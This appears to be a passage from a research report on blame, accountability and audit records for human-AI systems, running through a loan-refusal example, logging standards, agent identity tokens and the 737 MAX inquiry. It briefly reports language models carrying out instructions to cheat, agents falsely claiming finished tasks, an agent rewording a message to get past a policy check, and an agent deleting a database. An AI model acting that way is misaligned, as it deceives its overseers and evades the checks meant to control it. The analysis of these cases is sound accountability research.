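Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013), in *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, tested Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, which is 1/(1 + k), where k is the number of other changes needed before an agent's action makes the difference. They call a player "pivotal" if no other changes are needed, which gives a degree of 1. They suspected that people also care how "critical" a player is, meaning how much the team needs that player, as judged before anyone has acted.

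Suppose that all four members of a team fail at their tasks and the team loses. If the team needed only one success, each player was pivotal but not very critical, because any of the others could have won the game. If the team needed four successes, each player was critical but not pivotal, because a single success would not have changed the result. The formula gives each player a degree of responsibility of 1 in the first case and 1/4 in the second.

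Forty people recruited online judged the contestants in an invented game show. Each contestant had to click a set number of times on a dot that jumped after every click. The researchers varied team size and which combinations of successes would win, to change how pivotal player A was while keeping A equally critical, or the reverse. Participants first rated how critical A was in each challenge. They then saw who had succeeded and rated A's responsibility for the result on a slider.

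Both A's degree of responsibility and how critical A was affected the ratings. In one set of results from a single challenge, where A was always equally critical, the average rating rose from 48 out of 100 at a degree of 1/3 to 58 at 1/2, and to 82 or 90 at 1. But in two situations where A's degree was 1/2, the average was 25 when A was less critical and 66 when A was more critical. When every player failed, participants held A more responsible if all players had to succeed than if one success was enough, the opposite of what the formula predicts.

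Across all the situations, the formula's predictions correlated at 0.77 with the ratings, where 1 would be a perfect linear match. Combining the formula with a simple measure of criticality raised this to 0.90. The graded formula did only slightly better than a plain but-for test, which scored 0.74 alone and 0.89 with criticality. However, the but-for test can't explain why participants held players who weren't pivotal partly responsible.

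How much people blame a player for a team's failure can depend on which teammates also failed, not just how many. Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012), in *Finding fault*, tested the simpler explanation that people divide a fixed amount of blame among everyone who failed. In their team challenge, C and D both had to succeed, along with at least one of A and B. Participants blamed A more when only C succeeded than when only B succeeded, although three players failed each time. B's success made A's failure matter less because the team needed only one of them, whereas C's success brought the team closer to a situation in which A's success would decide the outcome.

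In the loan example, either the retrieval agent or an attentive clerk could have prevented the mistake, so both have a degree of 1 but neither was fully critical. Suppose the lender adds a second clerk who can also stop any letter. The first clerk's degree is still 1, but if people judge clerks as they judge game-show contestants, they will hold the first clerk less responsible than before. This is an extrapolation, because the contestants worked independently and the clerks would work in sequence.

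### Two drivers in one car

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked whether people judge a machine the same way as a human who makes the same mistake. In their stories, a car has a primary driver and a secondary driver who monitors the first and can override it. Either driver can be a human or a machine, and the car kills a pedestrian in one of two ways. In a "bad intervention", the primary driver is on a safe course and the secondary driver swerves into the pedestrian. In a "missed intervention", the primary driver heads for the pedestrian and the secondary driver doesn't swerve away.

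In the first study, 786 US residents rated from 0 to 100 how much each driver was to blame and how much each had caused the death. The table shows the averages of the two ratings, taken from an earlier version of the paper, *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018).

| Primary driver | Secondary driver | Who made a mistake? | Rating of primary driver | Rating of secondary driver |
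|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Machine | Machine | 19 | 84 |
| Machine | Human | Human | 16 | 87 |
| Human | Machine | Both | 78 | 53 |
| Machine | Human | Both | 57 | 73 |
| Human | Human | Both | 74 | 74 |
| Machine | Machine | Both | 68 | 69 |

When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver, whether human or machine. When both drivers made mistakes, participants blamed the human more, mainly because they blamed a machine less when it shared the car with a human than when it shared it with another machine. Acting last made no consistent difference to blame across the studies, so participants weren't treating the last driver to act as the one who decided.

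The formal measures don't predict this difference. When both drivers made a mistake, either could have saved the pedestrian by swerving, so both have a degree of 1. The model has no variable for whether a driver is a human or a machine. The result resembles a moral crumple zone, though here the human had as much power to prevent the death as the machine did.

Awad and colleagues repeated the missed-intervention test with stories that looked like newspaper articles. The 375 participants blamed the human driver 10.7 points more than the machine. In a sample of 2,000 people chosen to represent the US population, the gap was only 2.6 points. The human was blamed more in 33 of 40 demographic subgroups, so the direction of the effect seems reliable, but the effect may be quite small among the general public. Its cause is unknown, but participants rated humans and machines as equally competent,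 which rules out a perceived difference in competence.

Other studies seem to disagree. *The Double Standard of Ownership* notes that people often blame self-driving cars more than human drivers for similar accidents. Both findings could be true, since people might blame a machine heavily when it drives alone but less when a human in the car can share the blame.

### Teams of people and AI

The stories closest to the loan example come from Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*. In four experiments, 1,801 people in total were given a story about a two-member team at a bank that made a mistake while processing loan applications, such as discriminating against applicants. The team was either two people or a person and an AI system. The story gave no reason to think one member was more at fault than the other.

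Participants rated the human's responsibility 7 to 14 points higher on a 100-point scale when the other team member was an AI system. The difference was 0.24 to 0.71 standard deviations (Cohen's d), which is roughly small to fairly large. The effect appeared even when participants imagined that they were the human in the team, which is surprising because people usually try to avoid blame. Participants saw the AI as less autonomous, and this statistically accounted for the effect, whereas beliefs about whether the AI had a mind did not. The researchers didn't preregister their analyses, but they found the effect in all four experiments.

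If perceived autonomy is the explanation, people should shift blame to the AI when a story makes clear that it chose what to do. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, tested this with about 160 people and a story in which an AI system hacks into bank accounts, varying how much of the plan came from the user. The effect size in the table is a version of Cohen's d for paired ratings.

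| What the user asked for | What the AI chose | Blame for user (0–100) | Blame for AI (0–100) | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money, by hacking bank accounts | Nothing | 87 | 47 | 0.96 |
| Money | To hack bank accounts | 50 | 74 | 0.48 |
| Neither | To seek money, and to hack bank accounts for it | 49 | 73 | 0.44 |

Blame depended on who chose the hacking and hardly at all on who chose the goal. When the user ordered the hacking, participants blamed the user almost twice as much as the AI, even though they thought removing either one would have made about the same difference to the outcome. A but-for test therefore can't explain the difference in blame. In a further experiment, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles: the AI gave the instructions and the human did the hacking. Participants then consistently judged the human to be the greater cause, so autonomy isn't the whole explanation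 unless people assume that a human can always refuse.

When the story included the AI's developer, participants saw the user as less of a cause, but not the AI. Leaving out the developer therefore makes the user look worse, which is another reason for an investigator to be careful about whom to list as possible causes.

Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision*, described a legal recommendation that gave too little weight to mitigating evidence. They divided 300 adults equally among three versions of the story and measured perceived responsibility on a scale from 1 to 7. When the AI only searched for documents, the human reviewer scored 5.6 and the AI 2.0. When the AI wrote a recommendation that the reviewer could revise, the scores were 4.4 and 3.2. When the AI did most of the analysis and the reviewer mainly checked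 for procedural errors, the scores were 3.9 and 4.8. The version of the story accounted for 39% of the variation in the human's scores and 72% of the variation in the AI's.

These are large effects, but the three versions differed in what the AI did, how much authority the reviewer had and how easily the reviewer could intervene, so we can't tell which of these mattered. The participants were also all aged 18 to 35 and lived in one city. Still, the results suggest how people might judge the clerk. A clerk who only has to check the wording of letters resembles the reviewer in the last version, whom participants held less responsible than the AI but still substantially responsible.

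In all these stories, participants learn what each party did. People who work with several AI agents often have to work that out for themselves, and they may do it badly. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) had people play a naval battle game for $15 to $25, depending on their performance. One AI adviser recommended how many aircraft to use for defence and another how many to use for attack. Players made up to seven decisions before they saw the final result. They changed their strategy more after a bad game than after a good one, but they often blamed the wrong adviser and revised decisions that had little to do with the failure. The study is evidence that people make these mistakes, but because the analysis covers only 26 players, it is weaker evidence of how often they do.

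### Leaving the dishonest part to a machine

People also make choices with future blame in mind, and delegating to a machine may let them benefit from a lie without telling it. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested this with a task in which participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point reported. In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or instructed a simple program to do it. The researchers assigned them at random to one of four conditions:

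- **Reporting in person:** about 95% were honest.
- **Writing rules:** participants specified what the program should report for each number on the die. About 75% asked for honest reports.
- **Choosing training data:** participants picked one of three sets of example reports for the program to learn from. About 50% chose the honest set.
- **Setting a goal:** participants turned a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". About 15% chose full accuracy.

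In a second study, 801 participants could report the rolls themselves or delegate the task. About half delegated, and they were honest at rates similar to those in the first study.

The dial exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because only one of its seven settings counted as honest and even the setting next to it counted as partial cheating. But the results held when the researchers measured the size of the false reports instead. Köbis and colleagues think that vague instructions let people avoid the discomfort of spelling out a lie. This explanation fits the order of the results, although the researchers found no clear pattern when they asked participants about their moral emotions. It doesn't explain why people who wrote rules were less honest than people who reported in person, since writing a dishonest rule also means spelling out the lie.

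In a third study, 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language. They asked machines to cheat about as often as they asked other people, but the machines complied much more often. In this die task and a similar one about declaring income for tax, human agents carried out about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. Four language models carried out about 95% in the die task and 60% in the tax task. Newer models have replaced all four, so those rates may be out of date. This doesn't affect the findings on rules, data and dials, which are about how people instruct a program.

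Delegation can make people behave better or worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that people behaved more prosocially when they delegated to artificial agents in a game where a group has to contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. The same paper describes an experiment in which people used delegation to behave selfishly, choosing human agents who would donate the least on their behalf.

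A participant's choice to turn the dial to "maximize profit" was a but-for cause of the lies, because the program would have reported the rolls accurately on the other setting. The participant didn't choose any particular false report, so an investigator who looks only for an order to lie would miss this cause. Observers may miss it too, since Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed the AI more than the user when the user had set only the goal. But that user's goal was innocent, and people might blame a user more for setting a goal they knew the machine could reach only by cheating.

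### From ratings to accountability

Rating blame on a slider doesn't hold anyone to account in Bovens's sense, because nobody has to answer questions or face consequences. Nor does the participant have to defend the rating to the person blamed. Awad and colleagues add that people normally hear about real crashes along with emotional details and other people's opinions, which short stories leave out. They expect hypothetical cases to be a better guide to how people judge others than to how people would act themselves.

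Paid games show what people do when money is at stake, but the stakes are often tiny. In the die task, participants could earn at most 60 cents from ten rolls. The task also measures whether people cheat through a machine, not whom others hold accountable afterwards. Merz and Terrucha use the existing "trembling hand" game to study how participants punish a human or an AI decision-maker, which is closer to accountability than a rating is.

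It is also unclear what people mean when they blame a machine. Awad and colleagues suggest that people may be thinking of the company that made it, or may mean only that the machine caused the harm, as when someone blames a forest fire for driving people from their homes. Ratings of 53 for a car and 78 for its driver may therefore measure different things.

A mismatch between participants' ratings and a formula doesn't by itself refute the formula, which may measure something different from what participants had in mind. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility measures causal responsibility and leaves out intentions and duties, whereas a participant may take "responsible" to mean whose job it was. Lagnado and colleagues connect criticality with this forward-looking sense of the word. Participants may also imagine a different causal model from the researcher's, especially when a story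 leaves gaps. Or they may be wrong. For example, they may be biased if they blame a human driver more than a machine for the same mistake.

A mismatch between a formula and people's judgments matters more when someone defends the formula by appealing to intuition. Chockler and Halpern's voting example relies on the intuition that each vote matters more in a close election. If that intuition counts as evidence, so does people's tendency to hold a critical player more responsible than a pivotal one. A mismatch also matters to anyone who uses a formula to predict what a jury will think. It matters much less to a lender checking whether the correct credit record would have led to an approval, because the answer depends on how the lender's system works, not on whom people blame.

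## What records of deployed agents show

A lender needs a record of what its system did to find out how it handled an application. The tracing experiments used logs that researchers had collected for study, and fuller logs made the tracers more accurate. The company that runs a deployed system decides which records to keep, usually before it knows what anyone will ask.

In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe a scenario in which a company's agent reads customer records, queries an outside service and sends an email on an employee's behalf. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed information it shouldn't have. The company has to establish what happened, whether it broke a policy, and who or what was responsible. Nian and colleagues think most deployed systems don't let an auditor answer those questions with confidence.

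### What a record needs to contain

To trace an action to whoever took it, an investigator needs at least six pieces of information. The table gives them for the first step of the loan refusal.

| Item | What it establishes | Entry for the loan refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | On whose behalf the agent acted | The lender |
| Planner | Who set the task | Orchestrating agent |
| Executor | Who or what carried it out | Retrieval agent, copy 31 of 50 |
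| Tool | The software used, with its input and output | A search by name, which returned the namesake's record |
| Authority | The permission that covered the action | Permission to read applicants' credit records |
| Rules checked | Which rules applied, and the results | No rule required matching dates of birth |

Systems often neglect the last item. Besanson (2026) proposes in *SARC* that for every recorded action, an auditor should be able to determine which rules applied, where the system checked them, what the result was and how the system responded. Without this information, an auditor may be unable to tell whether a rule was followed. Suppose the lender requires a clerk to approve every refusal, but its log format has no field for approvals. Nian and colleagues prove that a missing field of this kind makes compliance undecidable from the log, however many events it contains.

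The record must also include what happened between the main actions. In the email case, the agent may have first tried to send a different message, been stopped by a policy check, reworded the message and then got a person's approval. If the log contains only the database query and the final email, an auditor can't tell a routine message from a successful attempt to get around the policy.

Solozobov adds that replaying a decision is not enough to evaluate it. The lender could feed the namesake's record back into the scoring model and get 430 again without learning that it was the wrong record. Solozobov defines six groups of fields that a decision record should contain and assesses how well four types of system can fill them. Systems with fixed rules can fill five of the six by design, while systems of agents that delegate tasks can't completely fill any. Solozobov based these ratings on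 an analysis of system designs, not on companies' logs.

Finally, someone may have altered the record. Nian and colleagues distinguish four levels of protection. At the lowest, people can change entries without anyone noticing. An append-only log prevents them from deleting or reordering entries. In a hash-chained log, each entry contains a code computed from the previous one, so a change to one entry breaks the links that follow. At the highest level, digital signatures let outsiders verify the log without relying on the system that produced it. If the lender signs its log only after the applicant complains, the signature can't rule out earlier edits.

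### Measuring how much of the chain survives

In another of Nian and colleagues' examples, agent A delegates a task to agent B. B calls a third-party skill (a packaged capability that an agent can load), and the skill calls an outside service that returns sensitive data. The log records B's call to the service, but not that A started the task or that the system selected the skill at runtime.

This log is accurate but incomplete. Anyone reading it would probably conclude that B went looking for sensitive data, even though A may have asked for exactly that data or the skill may have requested more than B needed.

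Nian and colleagues measure such losses by listing, for each action that matters to a policy, the true chain from the immediate executor back to the original principal. They then count how many members of the chain an auditor can recover, starting from the executor and stopping at the first gap. Attribution chain depth is the average of this count across these actions. Attribution completeness is the share of these actions for which the auditor can recover the whole chain.

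The following log for the loan refusal is invented. The clerks share one login, so the log shows that a member of staff released the letter but not which one.

| Action | True chain, starting with the executor | What the log identifies | Members recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the credit record | Retrieval agent, orchestrating agent, lender | Retrieval agent | 1 of 3 |
| Request the score | Orchestrating agent, lender | Both | 2 of 2 |
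| Draft the refusal | Orchestrating agent, lender | Both | 2 of 2 |
| Release the letter | Clerk, lender | Lender only | 0 of 2 |

Two of the four chains are complete, so attribution completeness is 50%. Chain depth is (1 + 2 + 2 + 0) / 4 = 1.25, compared with a true average of 2.25. The release counts as zero, even though the lender is named in the log, because the gap comes at the start of the chain.

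Under the same rule, the result in the A-and-B example depends on who counts as the executor. Nian and colleagues treat B as the executor, and if a user gave A its instructions, the auditor recovers one of three members. If we count the skill as the executor because it made the call, the auditor recovers none of four.

Both measures can mislead. If the lender also logged 100 routine lookups with complete chains, its attribution completeness would rise from 50% to 98%, but the two actions that matter most to the applicant would be no easier to trace. Chain depth tends to be higher in systems that delegate more, so recovering three members of a six-member chain scores better than recovering both members of a two-member chain. Calculating either measure also requires knowing the true chains, so the measures are more useful for testing a logging system in advance than for investigating a real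 incident.

A well-protected log can still omit part of the chain of delegation. Nian and colleagues report on Aegis, a tool some of them developed. It checks each tool call before the call runs and writes a signed, hash-chained record. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a test set, wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls, and added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. Its records reach the highest level of protection, but they capture the immediate executor and the session, not the full chain of delegation.

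### Agent identifiers

A log can identify an executor only if the executor has an identity to record. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposes attaching identifiers to some of an agent's outputs, so that others can connect an action to the agent and to its user, developer and deployer. An identifier can come with an "agent card" that contains more information about the agent.

The purpose of an identifier determines whether it should refer to a program or to one running copy of it. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, 2024) proposes giving IDs to instances, such as a single chat session. It compares them to the ID of a particular Boeing 747, which singles out one aircraft but also leads to information about others of the same type. The lender would need to find both the copy of the retrieval agent that attached the wrong record and the instructions it shares with the other copies.

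IDs could also link the activities of sub-agents back to the agent that gave them their tasks. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of an agent that divides a harmful task among sub-agents. It warns that attackers could steal IDs or use them to target particular agents and their users.

### Authorising an agent, step by step

Knowing which agent made a request doesn't show whether anyone allowed the agent to make it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect to combine the two kinds of information. OAuth is a standard that lets someone give a service limited access to their data, such as letting a calendar service read their itinerary from an airline. OpenID Connect adds a signed digital record, called an ID token, that identifies the user to a service.

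Suppose the lender uses this scheme to let its retrieval agent fetch credit records, and that the outside bureau holds them. The process would work as follows:

1. The lender's credit manager logs in to an identity provider, which issues an ID token for the manager.
2. The manager registers the retrieval agent with the provider. The agent gets its own token, containing a unique identifier and possibly a description of its abilities and limitations.
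3. The manager signs a delegation token, which refers to the other two tokens and sets out what the agent may do and until when. It can also say how to check whether the manager has withdrawn the permission, and where to log the agent's actions.
4. The agent sends the bureau a request together with the tokens.
5. The bureau checks that the tokens are genuine, that they belong together, that the permission is still valid and that it covers this request.
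6. The bureau releases the record or refuses, and can log what it did.

The third step is the hardest to do well. South and colleagues recommend limiting which resources an agent can use, such as folders or databases, because ordinary software can enforce these limits reliably. A user could write in plain language that an agent may edit one project's files but not see any financial folders. A language model would turn this into formal rules for the user to check before they took effect.

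The loan applicant's case could depend on how narrowly the manager writes the permission. If the token allows the agent to read any applicant's record, the bureau has no reason to withhold the namesake's. If it specifies the applicant's date of birth, the bureau can refuse to release the namesake's record, and the mistake never reaches the scoring model. But the manager would then have to sign a token for every application, and could end up approving them without thinking, as overloaded reviewers do.

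Agents that delegate to other agents need further rules. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposal, requires services to check the entire delegation chain and forbids agents from passing on more permissions than they have. In the A-and-B example, the service would then learn that A had delegated the task to B, which the log left out.

### What a signature proves

If all the checks pass, the bureau has good evidence that someone with the manager's signing key authorised this agent to make this kind of request, and that nobody has changed the terms since. A company can use the same kind of token to prove that an agent may approve refunds up to a fixed sum.

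The tokens don't show who chose the namesake's record. The retrieval agent may have matched the names badly, another agent may have told it which record to fetch, or someone may have manipulated it with instructions hidden in a document. The signatures would be equally valid in all three cases. Nian and colleagues also distinguish who had permission to act from who caused the outcome. They point out that delegation tokens cover the moment of authorisation but not the rest of the run.

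Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, a payment system for shopping agents, in September 2025. Shoppers authorise purchases by signing "mandates". A shopper present at the purchase signs a cart mandate, which lists the exact goods and the price. A shopper who wants the agent to buy something later without asking again signs an intent mandate, which sets conditions such as the type of product and a maximum price.

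The signed cart is a decision outcome in Bergstra's sense, and the shopper took the decision, at least if they read what they signed. With an intent mandate, the shopper decided only on the conditions. If the agent then buys a coat within the price limit that the shopper dislikes, the signature proves that the shopper allowed the purchase, but the agent chose the coat. The signature may be all a merchant needs to get paid, but a shopper who wants to know why the agent chose that coat needs a record of the options it considered.

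Knowing that an agent lacked permission is also useful. If the retrieval agent had fetched a record that its token didn't cover, the lender would know that the bureau had failed to check the token properly, regardless of why the agent fetched it.

### What deployed products disclose

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed survey of real products. It covers 30 widely used agents as they were at the end of 2025. The table shows how many had features that help users or outsiders trace an action.

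| Feature | Products out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Publishes a stable software label and network addresses that websites can check | 7 |
| Uses a browser-like label and ordinary home or local addresses | 6 |
| Signs its web requests cryptographically | 1 (ChatGPT Agent) |
| Has no documented practice of disclosing by default that it is an AI | 21 |
| Shows users a detailed trace of actions, with the agent's reasoning | 10 |
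| Shows summarised reasoning without a detailed trace of tool use | 6 |
| Provides no monitoring of usage, or only a notice when users reach a limit | 12 |

For most of these agents, a website therefore could not verify which product had sent a request. This has already led to disputes. According to Staufer and colleagues, Amazon threatened legal action against Perplexity because its Comet browser agent didn't identify itself as an agent. Perplexity argues that an assistant fetching a page for a user works just like a human assistant.

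These figures count what developers documented, not what their products can do, because Staufer and colleagues used public information and did not run tests. Only four of the 30 developers sent substantive comments on their entries. Companies may keep internal logs that they don't describe publicly, particularly for business products. On the other hand, an auditor may not be able to rely a year later on a trace that a user can watch on a screen. The survey is also a year old, and products may have changed.

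Even the companies involved may not see the whole chain. Staufer and colleagues give the example of HubSpot's agents, which customers configure for their own businesses. HubSpot can't anticipate every use, and the customer can't inspect the underlying model. If an agent makes a mistake, each company has only part of the evidence about whether the configuration or the model was at fault.

### Competing standards in late 2026

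Common standards would make the evidence easier to combine, but they are still at an early stage. *AI Identity* (2026) reported in April that no widely deployed token format contained a delegation chain that others could verify cryptographically. It also warned that developers who use unmodified OAuth often have to let the agent reuse its user's token. The service's log then attributes everything the agent does to the user, which is worse than recording no name.

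The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, is working on a draft called the AI Identity Management System. *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, December 2026) describes this draft and two independent proposals that are both called AAuth. One is now an input to work at the OpenID Foundation, and the other would extend OAuth. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology was still discussing general design principles in October, in the blog post *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026).

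People disagree about what to identify as well as about file formats. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that participants at the IETF's November meeting were still discussing whether OAuth's identifiers refer to a piece of software or to one running instance. Flanagan suspects that deciding what information to convey will be at least as hard as building the mechanisms to convey it.

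### Agents that ask for and give accounts

People use logs and tokens to examine agents. Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, argue that agents should also take part in holding one another to account. The process has the same stages as accountability in Bovens's sense, and the final judgement may lead to a remedy or a rule change as well as a penalty.

Their invented example is an earthquake relief operation. A delivery robot takes a longer route to stay clear of a robot rescuing casualties, then meets an obstacle that isn't on its map. The supplies arrive hours late, and the wounded get much worse. A human operator asks the delivery robot why it didn't take the direct route, then asks the rescue robot why it was there.

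Next, the operator asks why the delivery robot didn't request a new aerial survey. The robot answers that its rules allow this only when the mission's priority is above 5 and the map is at least a day old. The mission's priority was high enough, but the map was only two hours old. The operator lowers the minimum map age to one hour and sends a large drone with the urgent supplies.

A log of the robot's movements would have shown the delay but not the rule that prevented the request. The operator could have found the rule by inspecting the robot's program, but only after guessing that they should look for a survey request. Asking questions is a quicker way to find out why something didn't happen. In the loan example, an orchestrating agent that asked "which details did you match?" before drafting the refusal could have discovered the mistake in time.

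The process can also go wrong. The operator postpones maintenance on the mapping drones to get more frequent maps, and several drones stop working a few days later. The operator's supervisor then investigates and requires operators to consult a technician before reducing maintenance. Cranefield and Oren warn that such remedies can add up to bureaucracy, and that an agent should consider whether an inquiry is worth the effort before starting one. For example, a taxi arriving a minute late rarely justifies an investigation, unless the passenger missed an expensive flight.

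This is a research agenda, and nobody has tested whether a whole team of agents improves in this way. Agents based on language models may also give false accounts. In several of the case studies in *Agents of Chaos*, agents reported that they had finished a task when the state of the system contradicted the report. Investigators can use an agent's answer to find the right part of the log, but they still need to check the answer against it.

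### The costs of keeping more

A record detailed enough to explain a decision can reveal a lot about the people involved. In Flanagan's example, web tracking shows that someone visited several airline websites, while their instructions to an agent show that they want a cheap flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. If services can link the activities of all of a person's agents, they could learn far more than from ordinary web tracking. But a service can often confirm that an agent has permission without learning who gave it, so agents can be identified without identifying their users to everyone.

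The loan refusal involves a harder conflict, because to prove that the retrieval agent made a mistake, the lender has to keep the credit record of a stranger who never applied for a loan. Nian and colleagues suggest redacting or encrypting records, or keeping only hashed summaries, but they don't establish which of these would leave enough detail for an audit. A hash could prove which record the lender used if the bureau still had the original to compare it with.

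Companies face a similar choice about how much of each record to store. Solozobov's scheme has three levels of detail, so a company can keep only the required fields for most decisions and everything for a few. This saves money, but the company may have kept very little about a decision that someone later disputes. Cranefield and Oren doubt that there is a provably correct choice, because an agent has to decide what is relevant before it knows what anyone will ask.

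When several organisations are involved, each may have only part of the record. The lender's log and the bureau's log may use different formats, and one company may delete its entries before the other asks for them. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems that one organisation governs, systems that several run under shared rules, and systems in open environments with no central authority. At each step, the necessary controls become harder for any one organisation to apply. Nian and colleagues consider it an unsolved problem for organisations with partial logs to reach a joint verdict without any of them receiving the full record.

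Even without logs, text can carry evidence of which agent wrote it. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides a statistical signal in the text each agent writes. In teams of four to six agents, it correctly attributed 82% to 87% of the final text. In a test that removed all identifying information, its accuracy was about 22% to 24%, compared with at most 4% for other methods. The method can indicate who wrote a passage but not who asked for it, and it works only if someone built the signal in beforehand.

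Even a complete record may not show that anyone was at fault. For outcomes that several components produce together, Nian and colleagues replace the chain with a network, in which an arrow connects two components if the output of one influenced the other. In the earthquake case, the network would include both robots, the old map and the rule about surveys. The operator found something to change but did not blame either robot, because the delivery robot had followed its rules and given way to a more important mission, and the rescue robot was doing its job.

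## What accident inquiries found

A log usually starts when someone switches a system on, but the choices that lead to an accident may have been made years earlier. Accident investigators can trace those choices by interviewing staff, testing parts and reading design documents. They did this after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes and after a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The evidence on a more recent case, in which an AI agent deleted a company's database, comes from the companies involved.

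### Lion Air Flight 610

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea soon after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, found in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) that flight-control software had repeatedly pushed the nose down.

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, which affect how it handles when the nose is high. Boeing added the software, called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), to meet the handling rules and to make the MAX fly enough like the previous model that pilots wouldn't need simulator training. MCAS works only when pilots are flying by hand with the flaps up. If a sensor shows the wing meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS tilts the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to lower the nose. The aircraft has two such sensors, but MCAS used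 only one at a time.

On the Lion Air aircraft, that sensor was wrong by about 21 degrees. MCAS responded correctly to a false reading, much as the scoring model in the loan example correctly scored the wrong person's record. Several people could have prevented this before takeoff.

| Stage | Who acted | What they did | What could have prevented the accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification | Boeing, under the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Let MCAS rely on one sensor | Comparing both sensors |
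| November 2017 | Xtra Aerospace, a repair company | Most likely miscalibrated the sensor | Written instructions for the test equipment |
| 28 October 2018, Denpasar | Maintenance engineer | Fitted the sensor without recording the test values | A proper test, which would have revealed the error |
| 28 October, flight to Jakarta | Previous crew | Regained control but reported only some of the symptoms | A full entry in the aircraft's log |

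From take-off, the captain's control column shook to warn of a stall that wasn't happening, and the two pilots' displays showed different airspeeds and altitudes. The captain called for the checklist for unreliable airspeed, which the first officer took more than a minute to find. Neither the flight manual nor their training had covered MCAS.

In a little over five minutes, MCAS pushed the nose down 21 times. Each time, the crew raised it again with the electric trim, which also moves the stabilizer. But each trim input reset MCAS, so it could activate again five seconds later. The captain then handed control to the first officer, who didn't trim enough to cancel the next push. The force on the control column reached 103 pounds, above the regulatory limit of 75, and the pilots could no longer hold their altitude.

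The accident crew could have saved the aircraft by trimming for longer after each push, or by using two switches that cut off the electric trim. The previous crew had used these switches with the same faulty sensor and landed safely. But that crew took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to understand the problem, and a third pilot in the cockpit warned them that the aircraft was diving. Their captain also knew that engineers had just replaced the sensor. Recovery was therefore possible, but this one case doesn't show that most crews would have managed it. Like the election candidate who could have won by drawing the other straw, the accident crew could have prevented the crash but didn't know which action would work.

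### What Boeing assumed about pilots

During certification, Boeing classified an unintended MCAS activation as "Major", a category below "Hazardous" and "Catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would respond correctly within three seconds. Only the two higher categories required a detailed analysis of how a single failure could cause an accident. KNKT concluded that such an analysis could have revealed the danger of relying on one sensor.

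Boeing had tested unintended MCAS activation in a simulator with at most 0.6 degrees of stabilizer movement, although MCAS could move the stabilizer 2.5 degrees at low speed. The tests did not include a false sensor reading. Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations and judged them no worse than a single one, because they assumed pilots would fully correct each one before the next.

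KNKT points out that Boeing's probability calculations left out human error, even though the crew was often the safeguard against a failure. Boeing's assumptions about pilots followed FAA guidance and were standard in the industry. The FAA had also delegated part of the certification work to Boeing. KNKT found that Boeing hadn't submitted all the required documents and that the FAA hadn't supervised it closely enough, so the FAA's flight-control specialists may not have known how the design had changed.

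MCAS applied a fixed rule, as the orchestrating agent did when it compared 430 with 600, and would have failed the causal test for agency, so calling it the decision taker would be a mistake. The "Major" classification is a better candidate for a decision in Bergstra's sense, because it was a lasting record and determined which analyses other engineers had to carry out. KNKT attributes the classification to Boeing, not to any individual.

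### Disagreement about the second crash

On 10 March 2019, another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia after MCAS received false readings, bringing the deaths in the two crashes to 346. Ethiopian investigators named MCAS as the sole probable cause in their final report. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) and its French counterpart, the BEA, then published separate comments, which Flightradar24 notes is highly unusual.

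The NTSB said an object, most likely a bird, had broken off the sensor's vane, and that the Ethiopian investigators had left out the evidence for this. It also called their criticism of missing MCAS documentation misleading, because Boeing had sent the information to all operators of the aircraft four months before the crash. This is an important difference from the Lion Air case, but sending a document to an airline doesn't ensure that its pilots can use it in an emergency.

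Both agencies also objected that the inquiry had neglected the pilots' performance. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that some of those involved thought the pilots' performance played an even greater role than the design. The agencies did not dispute that MCAS had pushed the nose down, but they disagreed with the inquiry about which other causes its report should have examined. The choice of which causes to examine also affected the results of the formal methods in earlier sections.

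### A list of promises

Bergstra and Burgess (2019), in *A Promise Theoretic Account of the Boeing 737 Max MCAS Algorithm Affair*, organise the public debate as a list of promises. For each promise, they identify who makes it, to whom, its content and its scope, meaning who knows about it.

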